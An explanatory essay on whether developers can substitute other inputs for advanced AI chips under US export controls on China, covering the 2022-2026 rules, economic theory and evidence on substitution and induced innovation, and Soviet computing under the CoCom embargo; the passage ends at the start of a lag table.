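# Substitution among AI inputs when advanced chips are restricted

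## What AI development needs and what the chip controls restrict

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The American company Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China. A developer that cannot buy the chips may give up or seek the same capability by other means. Economists use the term substitution for producing the same output with a different mix of inputs. The more AI developers can substitute other inputs for chips, the less the export controls limit AI development.

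### The inputs, and where the compute goes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, code and images the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, written as software, that determine how the model is built and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used to train or run the model. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The remaining input is skilled people, who collect the data, write the algorithms and keep thousands of chips working together. Some of them also teach the model directly by writing example answers or grading its attempts.

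A trained model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Post-training then shapes what the model can do and how it behaves, using example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. As of early 2024, post-training typically took much less compute than pretraining, according to Sastry and colleagues, but this may not be true of today's models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download.

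AI developers use compute for experiments, training and inference. Researchers use experiments to test ideas on a small scale before committing to a large one, so a team short of chips takes longer to learn what works. The training run produces the final model, and inference is running that model to produce answers. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces a great many of them. Sastry and colleagues collected company estimates of inference's share, which was 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning in 2019–2021 and, according to Nvidia, 80 to 90% of AI computing. Those estimates predate ChatGPT, and they describe whole companies and markets rather than a laboratory racing to build the next model.

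All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so the first effect of a shortage is delay. If a training run needs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, a developer with 5,000 chips can in principle do the same run in 180 days. During that time, it cannot use those chips to serve customers or test ideas for the next model.

Developers want so many chips because of measured regularities called scaling laws. As compute, data and model size grow together, a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small positive number. Under this power law, ten times the compute reduces the error by the same percentage at any starting point. Because α is small, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has a higher error, but much less than ten times as high. How much this difference matters in practice is harder to say, because the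 laws predict average error well but performance on particular tasks much less reliably.

In the data that Sastry and colleagues used, the compute behind notable models grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. It doubled about every six months, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only roughly every two years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips.

### Why governments chose to restrict chips

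Governments can control chips because they are physical objects. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, and whoever hosts it can cut off a user by disconnecting it. By contrast, many developers can use copies of the same file at once. After a paper, a dataset or a set of model weights becomes public, copying it costs almost nothing and taking down the original achieves little. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

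Officials can also count chips and look up their speed and memory. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, though an owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, are a poor guide to who can build a model. Civil liberties also limit what a democratic government may do about where people work.

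Few firms can design leading AI chips, fewer can make them, and only a handful supply the manufacturing equipment. As long as the supply chain stays this concentrated, a rule that binds those firms affects nearly every buyer in the world.

Even if compute is the easiest input to control, Sastry and colleagues list reasons why controlling it might not be enough. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to divert chips, evade the rules or build their own supply chain.

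### US controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or items for its supercomputers. They also restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese chip plants without a licence. BIS justified the rules in that day's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, by citing China's use of such technology for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

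The 2022 rule identified restricted chips by their processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia kept selling to China by designing two chips, the A800 and H800, to get around the bandwidth limit. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, names both as targets of the next rule. BIS had come to believe that such chips could train models nearly as well as the restricted ones, according to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

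So on 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the bandwidth test with two other measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which is equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, which at that TPP means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. The density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many small, modern chips into the equivalent of the restricted ones.

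Under the same package, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a licence wherever in the world it took delivery of the chips, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). But the rule applied to acquiring chips, and CSET noted at the time that Chinese companies could still rent time on them from cloud providers, including American ones.

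In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip from sitting idle. The Biden administration also wrote an "AI Diffusion Rule" that sorted countries into tiers and extended export controls to model weights. The rule had little effect because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it (National Law Review, 2026).

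By then the focus was on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement that in practice stopped H20 sales. It let sales resume in July, but Beijing then obstructed them. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July over alleged backdoors in the H20, after which state media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and state-funded data centres lost permission to use foreign AI chips.

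The H200 is roughly six times as fast as the H20, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That ceiling is more than four times the level at which the licence requirement begins. The fee took the form of a 25% import tariff, described in Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The tariff applies because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also limits shipments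 of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. This allowance shrinks as a chip ages, because American buyers move on to newer models.

Few of the approved chips were delivered. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but none had received a chip. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told a congressional committee that exports so far were "minimal", Reuters reported in an article carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He gave no public figure, and he was answering members of Congress who thought the policy too lenient, so he had reason to stress how few chips had shipped. Later reports support his account. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to an unnamed source cited by the *Financial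 Times* and relayed by Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware puts that at 2.5% of the more than 400,000 that three large Chinese companies had approval to buy, but the two deliveries together come to closer to 5%.

Much of the hold-up came from Beijing, which approves each purchase individually and has kept most of the chips out of the mainland. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, while Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October and had now stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives both figures, which are hard to reconcile. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of the stored chips fell outside that quarter's sales or the count is too high.

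From mid-2025 on, Chinese developers were short of Nvidia chips partly because the US government would not allow sales of the best ones and partly because their own government would not let them import the ones it did allow. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Washington never approved the newer Blackwell generation. These two causes make it harder to treat China's experience as a test of what an embargo does. On 16 November 2026, BIS extended its controls from chip sales to chip rental, with a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies large amounts of remote access.

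### Finding chips elsewhere, replacing them, needing fewer

People use "substitution" for three different responses to a shortage. A developer may still train its models with chips but get them from another supplier. It may replace some of the compute with a different input, such as data, a finished model or human knowledge. Or it may find a way to get the same result with less compute.

The difference matters for policy because better enforcement can, at least in principle, cut off another source of chips, but it can't stop a developer from using other inputs in place of chips, which involves no transfer of chips. Developers with plenty of compute can also usually adopt methods that need less of it, so these methods can improve the restricted developers' results without bringing them any closer to the leader.

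There are six main routes to AI capability when advanced chips are restricted.

- A developer can get hold of the restricted chips anyway, by renting them in a data centre abroad or buying them from smugglers.
- A country can design and manufacture chips of its own.
- Researchers can find methods that reach the same performance with fewer chips.
- A developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's better one, a technique called distillation, in which the rival's model is the teacher and the new one the student.
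- A spy, a hacker or an insider can steal the weights of a finished model.
- A company can hire people who have already built such a model and know how it is done.

Renting, smuggling and domestic manufacturing supply chips from other sources, while more efficient methods reduce the need for them. Distillation and theft let a developer replace some of its own compute with what a rival has already used compute to produce. Both still require chips, since a student model must be trained and a stolen model needs hardware to run on. Hiring is harder to classify, but it can also replace compute with knowledge, because an engineer who knows which experiments failed at her last employer can help her new one avoid repeating them.

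## How economists measure substitution and induced innovation

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input, such as engineers, can replace another, such as chips. They also study induced innovation, a slower response in which a shortage changes what researchers choose to work on. Both ideas are much older than modern AI, and little of the evidence comes from AI companies.

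### The elasticity of substitution

σ measures how far a firm changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to wages. If σ is 2, a firm that wants the same output at the lowest cost will use about 2% less compute per worker. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 0.5% less, because its workers cannot do much without compute. At σ = 0 the firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a haulage company needs a driver for every lorry.

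The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function, or CES for short:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output (here, research progress), C is compute and L is research labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute, and the exponent ρ is calculated from σ. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as ρ approaches zero the function approaches C^a × L^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. They call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

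Suppose a laboratory starts with C = L = 1 and a = 0.5, so that Y = 1, and then loses three quarters of its compute.

- At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5. To get back to Y = 1 the laboratory needs 0.5 × √0.25 + 0.5 × √L = 1, which gives √L = 1.5 and L = 2.25. It needs 2.25 times the labour.
- At σ = 1, it needs √(0.25 × L) = 1, so L = 4.
- At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(2 + 0.5/L). However many people the laboratory hires, output stays below half of what it was.

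A smaller cut looks quite different:

| σ | Output after a 75% cut in compute, same labour | Labour needed to offset a 20% cut | Labour needed to offset a 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.22 times | 2.25 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.33 times | No amount is enough |

With a 20% cut, the laboratory needs between a fifth and a third more labour at all three of these values of σ. Hiring can make up for this cut unless σ is below about 0.24. For a 75% cut, that threshold rises to about 0.67. So coping well with a mild restriction doesn't show that a developer could cope with a tight one.

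### From Hicks to directed technical change

The formula takes technology as given, but research can change it. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This is the original idea of induced innovation. It doesn't explain why an inventor would prefer saving on the expensive input to saving on any other, since a dollar saved on any input reduces total cost by the same amount.

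In his 2002 theory of directed technical change, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu treats inventors as businesses that choose the most profitable project. When an input is scarce, it becomes more valuable, so inventors earn more from technology that gets more out of it. Acemoglu calls this the price effect. The market-size effect works against it, because inventors earn less from a technology when there is less of the input to use it with.

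In the simplest version of the theory, the market-size effect is stronger if σ is above 1, and the price effect is stronger if σ is below 1. When users can easily switch, the price of the scarce input rises only a little, while the market for technologies that use the abundant one grows. When they cannot switch easily, the price of the scarce input rises steeply. The theory therefore predicts research on making Chinese chips work better if they are a close substitute for Nvidia's. If nothing replaces advanced chips well, it predicts research on getting more out of each advanced chip.

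Hanlon (2013), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, makes two testable predictions about inputs that are close enough substitutes. When one input becomes relatively more abundant, inventors will improve it. If they improve it enough, its relative price will rise even though it is more abundant.

A shortage does not necessarily increase the total amount of research. Engineers who spend a year adapting software to weaker chips cannot spend that year on other work, and a company that loses revenue to an embargo has less money for research of any kind.

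In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Acemoglu asked when scarcity speeds up overall technological progress. The historian John Habakkuk had claimed that industry advanced faster in 19th-century America than in Britain because American labour was scarce. Acemoglu had pointed out in a 2008 draft that standard growth models give the opposite result, because in those models a larger workforce encourages invention.

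Acemoglu showed that scarcity of labour encourages technological progress when the new technology reduces the value of an extra worker, and discourages it when the technology raises that value. He also showed that in some standard models scarcity can never encourage progress.

His paper is about labour, but the reasoning also applies to compute. A developer short of chips has more reason to look for ways to train well on few of them, and less reason to look for methods that help only in enormous training runs it can't carry out. A chip shortage could therefore speed up some lines of AI research and slow down others, and the theory doesn't predict which effect would be larger.

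### Two natural experiments in cotton

Economists can rarely run an experiment on a whole industry, so they look for events that changed the supply of an input for reasons unrelated to the industry. For example, the American Civil War (1861–65) reduced the supply of Southern cotton to British mills, which had to turn to lower-quality Indian cotton.

In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, the published version of the 2013 draft, Hanlon (2015) used the war to test both predictions. The shift toward Indian cotton led inventors to develop technologies suited to it. As these came into use, they made the inferior Indian cotton more valuable to mills, and its price relative to American cotton rose back to its pre-war level even though it was now relatively more plentiful.

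Hanlon's evidence concerns the direction of invention, and it does not show that British inventors produced more in total than they would have without the war. The mills also had a workable substitute from the start, because Indian cotton was already on the market, so inventors only had to improve how mills used it. A country cut off from advanced chips is in a similar position only to the extent that it can get inferior chips in large numbers.

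During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade disrupted trade between Britain and the French Empire, but some French regions lost much more of that trade than others. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) compared regions that became better protected from British trade between 1803 and 1815, for reasons outside their control, with regions that stayed more exposed. The better-protected regions expanded mechanised cotton spinning more. Regions with more spinning capacity also had higher industrial value added per person into the second half of the 19th century, but not after that. In a 2015 draft, Juhász also reports that mechanised spinning firms in these regions had higher labour productivity.

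Juhász also showed, in an earlier version of the paper, that France and Belgium, both part of the French Empire until 1815, still had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries that the wars had not protected from British trade.

The blockade protected French spinners from a competitor, and they responded by adopting machines that British inventors had already developed. Chinese chipmakers are in a comparable position, because controls on Nvidia's exports leave them customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. The same controls hurt Chinese AI developers, who have lost an input, as the British mills did.

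Juhász warned against applying her result widely. She told the American Economic Association that arguments for protecting infant industries "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier", and multinational firms can now move technology and people around the world so easily that countries may reach the frontier much faster. Export controls are partly meant to prevent this.

### Compute and labour in AI research

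The most direct estimate of σ for AI comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They studied whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. If compute and research labour are complements, a laboratory with a million automated researchers would soon run short of compute to test their ideas. A country with many engineers and few chips would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

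Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to only 25. For each observation, they estimated the company's staff numbers, wages and research compute, and the rental price of compute. They measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the slope of that relationship is σ.

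The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. Firms do this when they can replace a more expensive input with a cheaper one.

In their alternative specification, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. They did this because, as leading models grow, a researcher may need larger experiments to find out whether an idea works on them. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still shifted spending from staff to experiments, as firms do when the input that is becoming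 relatively more expensive is a complement to the other. The estimated σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs needed in fixed proportions.

The two specifications give different results because research compute became cheaper per operation but more expensive per frontier-scale experiment. In the worked example above, σ = 2.58 means that a laboratory could make up for losing three-quarters of its compute with about 2.1 times the staff. If σ were zero, its output would fall to a quarter of its previous level, and hiring would not help. A developer that settles for smaller models can partly avoid this limit by running smaller experiments, so the limit is most severe for a developer trying to match the leader's scale.

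Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The baseline uses better data, but its result changed when they added training compute to the calculation, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. The frontier-experiments estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments, the input whose effect they were trying to estimate, never varies in the data. They acknowledge that the result "could be badly wrong".

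The baseline estimate isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. All the data come from years when compute was getting cheaper, and mostly from companies that could buy as many chips as they could pay for, whereas an embargo raises prices and limits how many chips companies can buy.

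Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements research labour, but leaves a full account of compute's roles in AI research to other work.

### Chinese firms under US controls

There is more data on ordinary Chinese companies. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS first proposed controlling 77 categories of goods, then dropped 18 after a review, so the study compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

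The affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value relative to those of the comparison firms. Their imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost US supply. The affected firms raised their research and development (R&D) spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications in technologies related to the controlled goods rose more, by 65.1%. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

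Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded as the market-size effect would predict. Their patent applications in the related technologies rose by 361%, while their other applications did not rise significantly. The percentage is so large partly because the increase, 0.07 applications per firm per year, was from a base of only about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so the group may include firms that entered the business because of the rule.

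Studies of the Entity List give a less consistent picture. Foreign organisations on this US government list need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology, and hundreds of Chinese organisations have been added since 2018. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), examined firms added between 2013 and 2019. Patent applications per firm fell by 9.9% relative to similar unlisted firms, and by 14.0% after adjusting for quality.

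The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and by some measures filed more. This suggests one reason the result differs from that of Liu and colleagues. The 2007 rule cut off firms' access to particular goods, whereas firms on the Entity List also tended to lose their American co-inventors.

Other researchers found that listing increased innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) reported more patent applications and R&D among companies on China's stock markets between 2017 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listed firms' R&D intensity (R&D spending relative to firm size) rose by 16.58% in the following year.

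A firm's ratio of R&D spending to total assets can rise because its assets have shrunk. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined the two separately and found no significant change in R&D spending, while total assets fell by about 6%. The fall in assets disappeared when they used another statistical method, and a 6% fall would raise the ratio by only about 6%.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found much larger losses of 58% of revenue, 33% of employment and 36% of assets in a sample that includes private companies. If a firm lost 36% of its assets but kept its R&D budget unchanged, its ratio of R&D to assets would rise by 56%, making it appear more research-intensive. Their employer, MITRE, paid for the study and works mainly for the US government, so it is not disinterested.

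Washington lists firms that it considers technologically important, and these were often already growing and patenting faster than others. Researchers who don't compare them with similar firms may credit the controls with growth that would have happened anyway. Cao and colleagues tried to correct for this, as did Hayakawa and Yang, and neither team found that listing increased innovation on average.

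Beijing's response also makes changes in R&D harder to interpret. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%, so the state may have been paying for R&D where it held steady or grew.

Unlike chip restrictions, tariffs on a firm's exports reduce its customers rather than its inputs. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found that a 10% increase in the tariffs on Chinese exports cut the affected firms' patent filings by 7.07% and their R&D spending by 15.4%, as the market-size effect predicts. A chip embargo combined with barriers to selling AI products abroad could therefore strengthen Chinese developers' incentive to invent around the shortage while reducing the money they have to do it.

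None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip rules. Hayakawa and Yang's data end that year. Albertson and colleagues use data through 2024, but they measure how Entity List designations affect firms' finances. Descriptive accounts, such as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), describe Chinese developers turning to compute-efficient models. But American developers also work on efficiency, and these accounts cannot show what Chinese developers would have done with more chips.

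### What patents leave out

Most of these studies use patents to measure innovation, because patents are public, dated and easy to count. A simple count gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough, so Cao and colleagues weighted each patent by how often other patents cited it within three years, relative to patents from the same year and field.

Where a firm files for patents depends on where it sells. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that Chinese patent applications abroad fell after US restrictions, and suggests that a shrinking American market had reduced firms' incentive to innovate and to file overseas. Anyone who counted only American or European patents might therefore mistake the effect of lost sales for a decline in firms' ability to innovate.

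Chinese patents are harder to trace to their scientific sources. One method uses citations to measure how far they draw on American science, but it covers only 1% of them, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026). The paper instead compares the wording of 6.7 million Chinese patents with that of scientific papers.

A patent is also weak evidence that a product works or that a firm can make it at a reasonable cost. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents after 2007 led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Patents are an even weaker measure of innovation in AI, because developers publish many training methods as papers and code and keep others secret. A method that halves the chips needed for a training run may never be patented.

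## Soviet computing under the Western embargo

The Soviet Union made computers for forty years under Western export controls. CoCom, the committee that coordinated those controls, began in 1949, two years before the first Soviet computer ran. Soviet organisations responded by designing their own machines, copying American designs, buying the equipment the West allowed them to have, and smuggling the rest. Western analysts compared the results machine by machine, which tests substitution more directly than counting patents does.

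### What CoCom restricted

By 1982 CoCom had fifteen members, including the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan. They agreed on lists of goods with military uses, and each member applied the lists through its own export licences. In computing, the main targets were powerful computers and chip-making equipment.

The embargo always had gaps. The first Western computer in the Soviet Union, a British Elliott 802, arrived in 1959, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). Communist countries later bought small and medium-sized IBM machines legally. Until about 1980, the Soviets also legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips. After Western governments restricted it, the Soviets got it through smugglers, according to *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary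 of Defense, 1985). The RAND report *Selling the Russians the Rope?* summarises critics' complaint that officials enforcing the 1970s controls concentrated on products and let know-how through.

### Machines that could not share programs

The first Soviet computers were close to the best in the world. In 1951 the Soviet Union became the first country in continental Europe with a working electronic computer that stored its own program, and in 1953 it became the third country anywhere to put a computer into serial production. The United States then pulled ahead. American firms that already sold cash registers and punched-card machines found that businesses would also buy computers to keep their records. The Soviet Union had no such industry, and its planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the military's main machines, the M-20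 and its successor the M-220, over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 computers of its 1400 series in three years.

The BESM-6, which went into production in 1965, was the most powerful Soviet computer of the period. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as any other in a mass-produced Soviet computer. But it was much less powerful than the American CDC 6600, which had come out a year or two earlier, and it had slow memory and unreliable storage and printers. Soviet factories built just over 150 BESM-6s in 12 years.

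Soviet computer models generally could not run each other's programs. Even two centres with the same model often couldn't exchange software, because users had to maintain their own machines and altered them in the process. The Ural-10 series of 1965 was the first Soviet attempt at a compatible family, in which a larger machine could run a smaller one's programs unchanged. It was hard to program and poorly suited to record-keeping, and Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000. IBM launched its own compatible family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

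### The decision to follow IBM

The Soviets decided in the 1960s to build a new family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the plan in about 1964, but the official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European allies signed an agreement. By 1966 the Moscow institute behind the BESM-6 was already citing IBM's new family in its plans, according to the Russian history site computer-museum.ru. The new computers were officially called the Unified System, or ES, but people usually called them Ryad, Russian for "row". National pride was a reason to prefer a native design, but East Germany, which was already copying IBM, argued successfully for the System/360.

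The main attraction of copying IBM's design was software. A computer that accepts the same instructions as an IBM machine can run programs written for IBM machines, and IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years writing them. Goodman saw no effective way for the West to withhold this software. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, much of the documentation was public, and communist countries that had bought IBM computers could join the IBM users' group and swap programs. Copying also gave the designers a target they knew could work, which mattered after the disappointment of the Ural-10.

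Soviet and East European engineers built their own circuits to carry out IBM's instructions, rather than copying its hardware part by part. For this they needed IBM's documents, both public and proprietary, more than its machines, according to the CIA's then-secret *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980). But the lowest level of IBM's software, which controls the circuits directly, was practically useless on Soviet circuits that ran at different speeds. The Soviets seem to have tried it anyway in the ES-1020, one of the smallest models, which may be why the first ones failed. Adapting IBM's operating systems took roughly as long as IBM had taken to write them. A stolen AI model, like copied software, still needs suitable hardware to run on.

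Copying also caused delays, because designers could not start on their own version of a machine until IBM had released it and shown that it worked. Once users had invested in IBM-compatible programs, the industry could not easily switch to other designs.

The Soviets kept some of their native designs. They made the BESM-6 until 1977, and Ryad used only a fraction of known Soviet computer-making capacity. Much of the rest went to military and scientific machines, although one of the new scientific computers, the Elbrus-1, also appears to follow an American design. The main native alternative to Ryad in general-purpose computing was the Ural-10, so it is hard to argue that the Soviets gave up a strong competitor to IBM when Ryad took over that field.

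### A design is not a working computer

The Minsk factory made a small first batch of ES-1020 computers and got them back for redesign within two months. Production of the whole ES family may have reached only a third of its target under the 1971–75 five-year plan.

To make the larger ES-1050 fast enough, Soviet engineers used a type of chip that ran extremely hot, probably because they couldn't manufacture the more conventional type well enough to reach the same speed. They mounted these chips on 12-layer circuit boards. American designers typically used no more than four layers for the same number of components, because each extra layer results in more faulty boards. Western publications had praised multilayer boards, and the CIA's analysts suspected that Soviet engineers hadn't noticed that American designers later became less enthusiastic about them. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did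 not work at all, for long periods after installation.

Maintenance was another weakness. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, then by how many printers and storage devices, so its managers had little reason to spend money on repairs for customers who could not go elsewhere. Goodman reports that repairs which took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating. The institute used its computing equipment for three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen.

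By 1979 several thousand Ryads were in operation, and the Soviet Union made more computers than any country except the United States. It was making more than it could properly support. Goodman took many of his examples from complaints in the Soviet press, so they probably include some of the worst cases. He also notes that the military and the KGB got far better service than ordinary users, and that outsiders knew little about how well these two users did with their machines.

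### Buying, smuggling and spying

In 1970 the KGB set up a directorate to collect Western science and technology, according to Oleson (2024). Western governments learned the scale of this effort from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in the summer of 1981 (Weiss 1996, *Duping the Soviets*).

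A CIA assessment from April 1982, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes dummy companies in the West that bought chipmaking equipment and shipped it from country to country to hide its destination. Buyers could also divert legally purchased computers by putting machines licensed for civilian work to military use. The CIA estimated that the equipment and know-how the Soviets had acquired could, if combined, meet all the military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the country's total needs. It did not claim that Soviet factories were actually producing that much.

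The 1985 report describes a programme in which weapons ministries requested particular documents and devices, and a state commission passed the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The programme brought in about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year. About 90% of the documents were unclassified. Military researchers used roughly a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware.

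The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, or 2.5 billion over the 1976–80 plan, and Soviet ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion over the same period. The comparison is rough, since the commission probably didn't spend the whole fund and the ministries counted savings from only some of the acquisitions. The larger benefit may have been time, because the documents and hardware could shorten a research project by two years or more.

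A second programme bought factory equipment in bulk, obtaining more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, some legally and some not. American officials identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that had helped divert restricted goods. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, had more than 75 firms at one time. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, through dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

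The American agencies that produced these figures had a stake in them. The 1982 assessment appeared while the Reagan administration was proposing stricter export controls and more work against industrial espionage, which would give intelligence agencies a larger role. The Defense Department released the 1985 report without naming the organization that wrote it. But Robert Gates, who led the CIA's analysts, hinted in a letter enclosing a copy (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*) that its "graphics and style" might look familiar. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger used the findings to argue that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union".

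Many of the figures in the 1985 report appear to come from Soviet records, which makes it less likely that American officials invented them. But Soviet managers had reasons to exaggerate how much they had saved. The passage on Ryad in the 1982 assessment repeats parts of the CIA's secret 1980 study almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

### How far behind

The dates that Goodman and the CIA give make it possible to work out several lags.

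| Step | Western machine | Soviet-bloc counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
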